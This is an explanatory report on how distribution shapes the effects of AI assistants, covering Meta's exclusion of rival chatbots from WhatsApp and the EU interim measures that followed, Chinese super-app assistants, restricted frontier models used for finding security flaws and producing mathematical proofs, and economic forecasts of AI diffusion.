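Apple has delayed its AI features in the EU twice, as Stan (2026) points out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The first features reached EU iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the United States. That first delay could help separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the model. If a comparison for that period found that the features had almost no effect, and one for 2026 found a large effect, the improvement in the product would be a likely reason, because both releases used the same channel. However, the two sets of features differ in more than quality, and people had become more used to AI by 2026.

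Android may provide a cleaner test in 2027. If Google opens its access points only in the EU, a rival assistant will be able to answer a wake word and act in other apps there but not elsewhere, while using the same model everywhere. A jump in its EU use would be strong evidence that a lack of system access had limited its use. If its EU use changes little, most people who wanted the assistant had probably already found it.

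## AI assistants in messaging apps

WhatsApp has more than 2 billion users, who already spend much of their day exchanging short messages, so an AI assistant fits easily into the app. In 2025 its owner, Meta, gave its own assistant the best position in the app and then shut out rival assistants. Italian and EU competition authorities intervened, and the Italian case made public some figures that companies normally keep private, including how many people used each assistant inside WhatsApp and what happened when one company tried to move its users off WhatsApp.

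### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries in March 2025. According to a December 2025 decision by the Italian competition authority (AGCM, 2025), Meta put a Meta AI icon on WhatsApp's main screen and a prompt to ask it questions in the search bar. Meta later added an "Ask" button to the search bar and offered Meta AI as an option whenever someone forwarded a message. People who wanted to use ChatGPT in WhatsApp had to add it as a contact.

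Meta told investors on a call in April 2025 that Meta AI had almost a billion monthly users across its apps, and that they used it most in WhatsApp. But only 14% of US adults told Pew in February 2026 that they ever used Meta AI. Part of the gap is geographic, because Apple's iMessage is the leading messaging app in the United States, as Meta acknowledged on the same call. The two numbers also measure different things, since a monthly count can include someone who tapped the search bar once, perhaps by accident, and who may well tell a pollster that they don't use Meta AI.

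Daily figures from Italy suggest that most use was light. AGCM put Meta AI's daily users on WhatsApp at between 500,000 and 1 million in November 2025, publishing only ranges to protect business secrets. WhatsApp has over 37 million users in Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, so at most 2.7% of them used Meta AI on a given day, eight months after it began appearing in the app. If a third of WhatsApp's Italian users opened Meta AI at least once a month, the average monthly user did so on only one or two days. ChatGPT, which had none of Meta AI's buttons in the app, had between 50,000 and 500,000 daily users on WhatsApp in Italy. Meta AI could therefore have had anywhere from slightly more daily users than ChatGPT to 20 times as many.

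Meta also had reason to care about light users. It planned to spend at least a year building Meta AI's audience before trying to make money from it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that people can easily switch between assistants that know nothing about them, but that an assistant's memory of past conversations would increasingly set it apart. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) warned when it announced its investigation in July 2025 that users could become "locked in" as Meta AI's answers grew more relevant to them.

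### The ban, the fee and the order to restore access

Until October 2025, Meta welcomed other companies' assistants. They reached people through the WhatsApp Business API, the programming interface that businesses use to exchange messages with customers. Meta initially charged for these conversations. Factoria Elcano, the Spanish company behind an assistant called Luzia, told AGCM that its payments rose from about $5,000 a month to over $1 million in little more than a year. In November 2024, Meta made service messages, mainly replies to customers, free for all businesses, explicitly including AI conversations.

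On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to bar companies from using the interface if an AI assistant was their main product there. A restaurant, for example, could still use AI to take orders. Meta kept sole discretion to decide which companies the ban covered. It applied immediately to newcomers, while assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave. OpenAI offered to help pay for the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt some types of message, but AGCM found that neither proposal succeeded.

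On 24 December, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms immediately while it continued to investigate (*A576*, 2025). The order covered only Italy. The European Commission had opened its own case on 4 December for the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The ban took effect there on schedule, and OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp.

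On 9 February 2026, the European Commission warned Meta that the ban appeared to break EU competition law (*Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). On 4 March Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission replied in April that the fee seemed to exclude them just as the ban had. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, with further penalties for each day of delay.

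The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain. A charge per message can easily have that effect on a free assistant. If someone gets 300 replies a month, each cent charged per reply costs the assistant's owner $3 a month for that person, before the cost of running the model. But Luzia grew while paying Meta's earlier charges, so a fee does not necessarily keep rivals out. Whether it does depends on how the fee compares with what an assistant can earn from each user.

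### The legal test for interim measures

Competition investigations often take years, but Article 8(1) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission impose temporary orders, called interim measures, before an investigation ends. The Commission must show an apparent infringement and an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, not just losses for one company.

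On the first condition, the Commission found that Meta appeared to have dominated the market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023, and appeared to be abusing that position by refusing access. A dominant company does not generally have to share what it has built. In an analysis of the order, the law firm Steptoe explains that refusing access from the start is usually illegal only if rivals cannot do without that access, but the threshold is lower for withdrawing access already given. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* draws on the EU court's ruling on Android Auto, Google's system for cars, to argue that Meta has less freedom to exclude a competitor from the WhatsApp Business API, which it built for other companies to use, than from something it built only for itself.

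The Commission's case on the second condition is harder to assess because it depends on a forecast. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) warned that the market could tip towards one company before the investigation ended. The Interaction Company of California, which makes an assistant called Poke, told AGCM that people might get used to Meta AI as the only assistant in WhatsApp and not go back to its rivals once those rivals returned. The Bing experiment suggests that habits formed this way can last. But Gemini's gains on ChatGPT in 2026 show that people can switch AI assistants fairly quickly, so an early lead may be easier to reverse than the Commission fears.

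The Commission had used this power only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In the Meta case, it did not use the Digital Markets Act, which it was applying to phone assistants at the time. Steptoe points out that the Act's messaging rule helps rival messaging services connect to WhatsApp but does not cover AI assistants that want to use WhatsApp's business interface.

### How much rivals depended on WhatsApp

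The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the decision rejects Meta's argument that its rivals did not need WhatsApp. The Italian decision describes what several of these rivals told AGCM about their dependence on WhatsApp. The table adds public statements by OpenAI and Microsoft.

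| Assistant | Other ways to reach users | Experience on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Its website and apps | More than 50 million people used it there |
| Copilot | Windows, Office, its website and app | "Millions" of people used it there |
| Luzia | Telegram, its own app from January 2024 and its website from April 2025 | Its monthly users fell by 50–60% after Elcano tried to move them to the app |
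| Poke | iMessage and text messages | Its main route to users in Europe |
| Gemini, Claude and Grok | Their own apps and websites, and in some cases an incumbent platform | Never available there |

ChatGPT did not need WhatsApp to succeed. It became available there in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched, when it was already the most widely used chatbot. OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) gives a total of 50 million WhatsApp users for roughly the next ten months. Even if all of them had used it every week, they would have equalled about 6% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025. Gemini and Claude also grew large without WhatsApp.

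OpenAI told AGCM that most of ChatGPT's WhatsApp users had never used ChatGPT before, and that nearly all of them used it only on WhatsApp. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 described WhatsApp as a place where people could try ChatGPT before "graduating" to OpenAI's own app. The document also gave a defensive reason for being on WhatsApp, which was to counter Meta's advantage in distribution. When OpenAI encouraged WhatsApp users to move to its app in late 2025, only a very small share of weekly users downloaded the app and began using it.

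Luzia's figures are more worrying for a small company. Elcano launched it on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023, and it had no app of its own until 2024. Elcano predicted that at best between a quarter and half of Luzia's WhatsApp users would follow it elsewhere after the ban, and at worst fewer than a fifth. The forecast is consistent with what had happened in 2024. Poke may be even more exposed to a ban, because Interaction designed it to work inside conversations and says a separate app would be much less useful.

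All these companies wanted AGCM to intervene, so they had a reason to exaggerate their dependence. Also, if most people won't install a free app to keep using an assistant, they may not value it very much. They may have used it only because it was there, although a small inconvenience can also put people off something they would have liked. The number of people who leave isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would also need to know whether those people moved to another assistant and were as satisfied with it.

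Even if the companies are right, the ban probably had more effect on which assistant people used than on whether they used one. WhatsApp users in the EU still had Meta AI, which was easier to find than the assistants they had lost. Someone who had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp to translate a message or check a recipe could ask Meta AI instead. Some people will have lost an assistant they preferred, and Meta faced less pressure to improve its own, but the effect on total AI use was probably much smaller than one might expect from the loss of 50 million ChatGPT users worldwide.

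Comparing Spain with Italy could show whether Meta's WhatsApp ban reduced AI use or mostly moved people from one assistant to another. Because of the Italian order, Meta could enforce the ban in Spain but not in Italy from January to March 2026. If total use of AI assistants grew equally fast in both countries while Luzia lost users only in Spain, the ban mostly moved people between assistants. Slower growth in Spain would suggest that some people stopped using AI when their usual assistant left WhatsApp. The comparison would work best for small assistants that stayed on WhatsApp in Italy, since OpenAI and Microsoft had announced their departures before the Italian order.

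### Meta's objections and appeal

Meta's first defence was that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). This is plausible, since someone chatting with an assistant can send more messages in an hour than a shop's customer sends in a year. But limits on volume or a charge that covered the cost would have solved the problem, and OpenAI had offered to contribute. The Commission's decision rejects the argument that technical pressure justified excluding rivals.

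Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* reports that Meta also denied that the WhatsApp Business API is "a key distribution channel" for chatbots. Interaction replied that Meta had made WhatsApp the centre of its own plan to spread Meta AI. But Meta AI has a button on the main screen and a place in the search bar, while a rival has only a contact that people must find and add, so WhatsApp could be a very good channel for Meta and a mediocre one for everyone else. Meta's claim seems right for ChatGPT and Gemini, but wrong for Luzia.

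After the June order, Meta complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, which it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta has a point about who benefits, because the order applies to every general-purpose assistant and so helps a company with a billion users as well as a start-up that might otherwise close. A fee that rose with an assistant's size could have protected start-ups at less cost to Meta. But the order only restores terms that Meta chose in 2024, when it made service messages free for all businesses.

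Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court agrees. Steptoe describes a precedent that favours Meta. In 2001, under older rules, the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but the court suspended them within months because it doubted both the legal reasoning and the claim of irreparable harm. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

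The main investigation has no deadline, but the interim measures expire in June 2029 at the latest. Steptoe expects the final decision to depend largely on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. If Steptoe is right, the success of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will help Meta, and the Commission will need good evidence about smaller companies. Its best evidence could come from the effects of the interim measures. If small assistants return to WhatsApp and grow quickly there while their own apps do not, Meta will find it harder to argue that the channel is unimportant.

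### Assistants in Chinese apps and phones

China's largest technology companies also own both AI assistants and the apps that could distribute them. Tencent owns WeChat, which more than a billion people use for messages, payments and other services. Alibaba owns the shopping app Taobao and has close ties to the payment app Alipay. ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. But DeepSeek, a small AI lab with no such platform, changed the market in early 2025. It released its R1 reasoning model that January, and within weeks its free app had tens of millions of users. As with ChatGPT, people sought out a product that seemed clearly better than what they already had.

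DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, which let anyone with enough computing power run the model. Larger companies could therefore put it into their own products almost immediately. In February 2025 Tencent added R1 to its Yuanbao assistant and began testing it in WeChat's search. Yuanbao then rose to the top of Apple's download chart in China. The better model surely helped, but Tencent was also advertising Yuanbao heavily.

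By August 2025 ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had taken the lead from DeepSeek, with nearly 160 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 140 million or so, according to estimates by the Chinese analytics firm QuestMobile. ByteDance could promote Doubao on Douyin, and it had added voice, image and video features that DeepSeek's app lacked. Tencent's Yuanbao remained well behind both, even though Tencent had made it available as a contact inside WeChat that April. App counts understate Yuanbao's reach because they leave out people who use it only within WeChat, but owning China's main messaging app had not made Tencent's assistant the most popular.

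Alibaba has focused on what its assistant can do in its other services. It launched an app for its Qwen models in November 2025 and connected it to Taobao, Alipay and its travel and map services in January 2026, so that people could order food or book a trip by asking. Alibaba said at the time that the app had passed 100 million monthly users. A rival with a better model could not easily copy these features, because it would need Alibaba's cooperation to place the orders.

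ByteDance tried to get around that problem by building its assistant, Doubao, into a phone. In December 2025, it and the manufacturer ZTE released a test version of a phone on which Doubao could read the screen and tap buttons in any app, much as Google's Computer Control lets Gemini do on Android. Within days, some people who used it with WeChat were logged out, and Alibaba's apps and several banks' apps also restricted it. Tencent reportedly said the assistant had probably triggered existing security checks. ByteDance turned off Doubao's control of WeChat and limited what it could do in financial apps and some games.

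The security concern was reasonable, since an app cannot easily distinguish a helpful assistant from a program that has taken over someone's phone. But Tencent and Alibaba also had their own assistants to protect. In the European disputes over Siri AI and Android, the company that controls the phone decides which assistants get access. ByteDance had that access on ZTE's phone and still could not complete a task in WeChat without Tencent's consent. An agent that books, pays and sends messages therefore needs permission from the companies that run the apps as well as the company that controls the phone.

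## Frontier models that had effects before wide release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws in software to release to the public. A model with so few users can still affect many people, because fixing a flaw it finds in a browser protects everyone who runs that browser. Discoveries in cryptography and mathematics can also spread without the models that produced them, though how soon they affect society depends largely on who else has to act first.

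### Claude Mythos and software flaws

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. They used Mythos to search their own software for flaws. By late May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

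The Firefox comparison suggests that Mythos's greater capability mattered, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says that public models can find many flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones.

Mozilla could find flaws in Firefox, fix them and release the fixes through ordinary updates, so few other people had to do anything. Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, was harder to fix. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported the following progress on 22 May.

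| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked because they asked for them. More patches were on the way, since maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic makes a flaw public. But several maintainers said they had too little time, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

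The backlog was still large nearly five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Both figures are less than 2% of all findings.

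The headline counts probably overstate the danger too. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn reports than fixes. That comparison may be unfair, since withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than repairing a real flaw.

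A weaker model led to faster repairs where fewer people had to cooperate. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the businesses fixing their own code. For open-source software, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. A better model can still help if it writes patches that maintainers trust, and many Glasswing partners have started using Mythos to write patches for their own software.

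In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is partly why a model used by a few hundred organisations could matter to much of the world. But Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools to defend themselves. The restricted release gave the most important defenders a head start, but others benefited only to the extent that patches reached them.

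OpenAI took a similar approach in September, planning to release its Astra model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Urgent patches and the November outages

A patch works only once the people who run the software install it, and installing it in a hurry can break things. In October 2026, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the authorities urged organisations to update quickly. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that this work led to some limited outages and delays.

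One of those outages may have been at the US National Security Agency (NSA), where an internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November. The NSA said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after the PHP patches. The two explanations are compatible, because installing patches is a form of maintenance.

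The NSA outage was one of several that month, and the evidence does not support blaming AI for the others. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had problems. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. A restricted model did not necessarily find the PHP flaws either, since public models can also find many flaws.

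The link to AI is therefore indirect and, so far, small, but it does point to a trade-off. Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before they install them, because attackers can now find and exploit flaws more quickly. Less testing also means more faulty updates will get through. An attack on a hospital, or a faulty update that takes a bank offline for a morning, could affect people who have never used an AI product.

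### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in some widely used cryptographic methods while testing unreleased models. The flaws come from the mathematics behind those methods, so they had existed all along. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and are keeping their methods secret.

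A weakness in one cryptographic method can affect almost everyone online, because banks, websites and phones often rely on the same few methods. An attacker needs only one practical way to exploit the weakness, while defenders have to replace the method everywhere it is used. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies say these methods do not share the weaknesses of the old ones.

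Earlier that week, on 30 November, Anthropic had published a separate theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current security but lowered its long-term confidence in a type of lattice. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's technical guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Organisations therefore have to move to a replacement that Anthropic trusts somewhat less than it did, though still more than the cryptography they use now.

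Within days, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, cybersecurity shares rose, and eight large technology companies backed the government's call for faster upgrades, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The market moves are hard to interpret, because false or exaggerated fears can move prices just as real discoveries can. Rumours were also spreading that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

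Better security will take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first intended. US federal agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Software makers, banks and device manufacturers also have to act. Delay could do harm even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because an upgrade can't protect data that has already been copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later.

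A weakness in a cryptographic method is much easier to deal with if it is found before anyone depends on the method. In July, Anthropic used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says neither finding affected systems in use. HAWK's designers and the people considering it had to respond, but ordinary users didn't have to replace anything.

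### Proofs from unreleased models

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster algorithms for two standard problems in computer science. An internal Anthropic model discovered the main algorithm. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

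The textbook methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ steps for a network of n points. After decades of failed attempts, most researchers believed no algorithm could lower either exponent. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

These results matter to theorists because of reductions, which turn one problem into another. If problem A can be turned into problem B, a fast method for B also solves A. Researchers had mostly used reductions in reverse, to argue that B must be hard because A seemed hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) estimates that 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM in this sense, and a similar number to APSP. When 3SUM and APSP turned out to be easier than expected, the existing reductions immediately gave faster algorithms for many other problems, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures.

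The new method multiplies two matrices, or tables of numbers, when only some entries of the product are needed. Suppose the first matrix has N rows and D columns, the second has D rows and N columns, and D is much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, of which only N²/√D are needed. Calculating those entries one by one takes about D steps each, or N²√D in total. Standard fast methods take slightly more than N² steps because they calculate every entry. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps because it skips work that contributes only to unneeded entries.

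The practical gain is tiny for now. Ignoring the fixed overheads of each method, the saving for 3SUM is:

Old steps ÷ new steps = n² ÷ n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a list of a million numbers, the ratio is about 1.01, so the new algorithm saves about 1% of the steps, and its overheads could easily exceed that saving. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the work to halve, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most programmers would benefit only if theorists lowered the exponents much further or found simpler versions, and engineers then built them into widely used software. The proof's immediate effect is on what a fairly small group of researchers believe and work on.

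Claude checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams also had to simplify, strengthen and explain the algorithm to make the proof usable by other researchers. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about AI's work on cryptography, such checks still require experts because someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

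Experts' understanding may already be falling behind. In late October, Anthropic released *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), another result from an internal Claude model. The paper refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly some logic puzzles get harder as they grow. Lean verified this proof too, but according to Anthropic's entry on the website Hexagon, the text is mainly AI-generated and humans understand only "some parts" of it.

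The 3SUM proof may not have required an unreleased model. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities, without success. Vassilevska Williams believes that public Claude models could have found the proof with two simple prompts, given her group's old notes and two earlier papers, though the right prompt is easier to write once the answer is known. If she is right, the main obstacle was that nobody had thought to ask, which would be a reason to give more experts access to good models.

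OpenAI's unreleased models also solved open problems, at very different costs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra resolved or made substantial progress on ten problems, using text that would have cost customers about $2,000 at the public prices of Sol, another OpenAI model. A larger effort in September resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours. Across all the problems they attempted, they produced about 300 billion tokens, which are small units of text. Willison calculates that the tokens would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.

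The Navier–Stokes proof also drew on earlier human work. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Luis Martínez-Zoroa and a colleague developed the approach it used. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and adopted their method. OpenAI denied this. Like the 3SUM result, the proof has little immediate practical use, because it does not by itself give engineers a faster way to calculate airflow over a wing.

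### AI research inside the labs

A model can affect AI research with less outside involvement than any other field, because the company that builds the model can also be its first user. Its researchers can use an unreleased model to write code, suggest experiments and analyse the results. If that helps them finish a better model sooner, they can use the better model to speed up work on the next one. For example, if an unreleased model makes a lab's research 1.5 times as fast, a lab that uses it internally for a year makes 18 months' worth of progress while the public still sees the old product.

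AI companies already use coding agents heavily in their own work. But writing code is only part of AI research, so even a lab where AI wrote all the code might not improve its models much faster.

The mathematical results are better evidence that internal models can do original research. But a computer can check a proof quickly. Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes result in 17 hours, whereas researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. A method that helps a small model may also not help a large one. AI may therefore speed up AI research less than its progress in mathematics suggests.

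A simple formula captures this objection:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c ÷ k)

Here c is the share of research time that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes that part. If coding takes 40% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, research overall becomes about 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would make research only about 1.7 times faster, because the other 60% of the time is spent on things like waiting for experiments. If AI could make 90% of the work ten times faster, research would become more than five times faster.

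The strength of the feedback therefore depends mainly on how much of the work AI can speed up. People who expect strong feedback can reply that better models also reduce the need for experiments, because they could choose more promising ideas and stop failing runs early. They could also make training software more efficient, so that the same chips do more. Sceptics can answer that AI systems doing research need chips too. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes used computing power that OpenAI could otherwise have used for training or for its customers. More chips would ease both limits, but companies need time to build data centres, however good their models are.

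Until a lab releases its improved model or uses it on an outside problem, the speed-up affects few people beyond the lab's staff. But it could shorten the time everyone else has to prepare. For example, maintainers who were struggling with reports from Mythos in May would have less time to clear their backlog before a stronger model found more flaws.

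## How forecasts weigh capability and distribution

Forecasts of AI's effects usually start with how good the models will become, but they differ widely on how quickly those models will affect the economy. Some forecasters expect a capable model to change the economy within months, while others expect the same model to take decades to have its full effect. They don't always state the assumption about diffusion that produces this difference, so readers have to look for it in the forecast's reasoning.

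### From better models to effects

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose models speed up research on their own successors. By early 2026 OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. By March 2027 it has a model that codes better than any human, and over the rest of that year AI overtakes people at every task. Little of this progress depends on customers, because OpenBrain is the main user of its own best models.

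In the AI 2027 scenario, AI spreads through the economy when OpenBrain releases cheaper versions of its models. In late 2026 it launches Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1, and AI starts to take some jobs. In July 2027 it launches Agent-3-mini, which also costs a tenth as much as the full model, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. Employers therefore have weeks or months to respond, although the US Defense Department adopts AI slowly because of its procurement rules. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander puts the automation of most of the economy at about 2029.

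The project has since revised its forecasts several times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tries to date the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

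Months left = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, gives median estimates of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which would put the Automated Coder about 21 months away. With u = 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, it would be about 44 months away. The date is therefore quite sensitive to today's uplift, which METR has struggled to measure.

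The formula has no term for offices, phones or customers. The update's second method treats the leading company's revenue as a function of capability. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But distribution raises revenue too. When OpenAI earns more by showing advertisements to existing ChatGPT users, this method could overstate how much the company's models have improved.

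Narayanan and Kapoor centre their forecast on diffusion and expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fairly efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints still hold up the rest. In law, competition may absorb the gains, because if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents twice as fast, each may file twice as many.

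Narayanan and Kapoor's critics dispute different parts of their argument. Alexander disagrees mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design can't remove external obstacles, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields, but objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This objection is about the size of AI's effects, so it could be true even if they take decades.

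The forecast is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and say only that 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also say a breakthrough in capability should not make anyone doubt their view. Unless AI achieves self-improvement, evidence against their view would have to come mainly from adoption and its effects, and that evidence arrives slowly.

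*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, takes almost the opposite approach. It describes a loop in which investment buys "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people are paid for. Output then grows, and some of it pays for more chips. Under the default settings, according to Epoch AI's documentation, AI can do 20% of tasks at about 10^30.5 operations of effective training compute and all of them at 10^36.5. Each tenfold increase between those levels adds about 13 percentage points.

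Tasks in GATE depend on one another, so the ones AI can't do limit the value of the rest. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for a share f of all tasks and no worker changed jobs. The economy's effective labour would then be multiplied by:

(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ, −0.65 by default, sets how strongly the tasks limit one another. If the share of tasks automated, f, is 30%, effective labour rises by 73%. This helps explain why *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) finds that growth can exceed 20% a year with only that share automated.

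But GATE has no step in which an employer decides whether to use AI. Once AI can do a task, an imaginary planner assigns computing power to it, and the main delays come from building chips and other equipment. If employers had adopted AI for only a quarter of the tasks it could do, f would be 7.5% and effective labour would rise by about 13%, not 73%. Leaving out adoption makes a large difference, but so does uncertainty about the models. Epoch AI's range for the effective training compute needed to automate every task is 10^33 to 10^41 operations.

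GATE's default settings produce 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They tested three additions that slow growth in the model, including one in which workers never move to new tasks, and still got 12% growth once AI had automated 40% of tasks. GATE also omits things that could make growth faster, such as progress in other technologies. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. GATE is more useful for asking what AI could do to an economy that adopted it freely than for predicting when that will happen.

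Consultancies tend to start from diffusion instead. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI spreads steadily and raises US productivity by about 3.5% over ten years, or roughly a third of a percentage point a year.

| Forecast | Where diffusion enters | Assumed speed |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | When the leading company releases a cheaper model | Weeks or months, but slower in government |
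| Narayanan and Kapoor | At every stage after invention | Years to decades, even if models improve quickly |
| GATE | No separate step, only the time needed to build chips and equipment | Immediate once AI can do a task and has the computing power |
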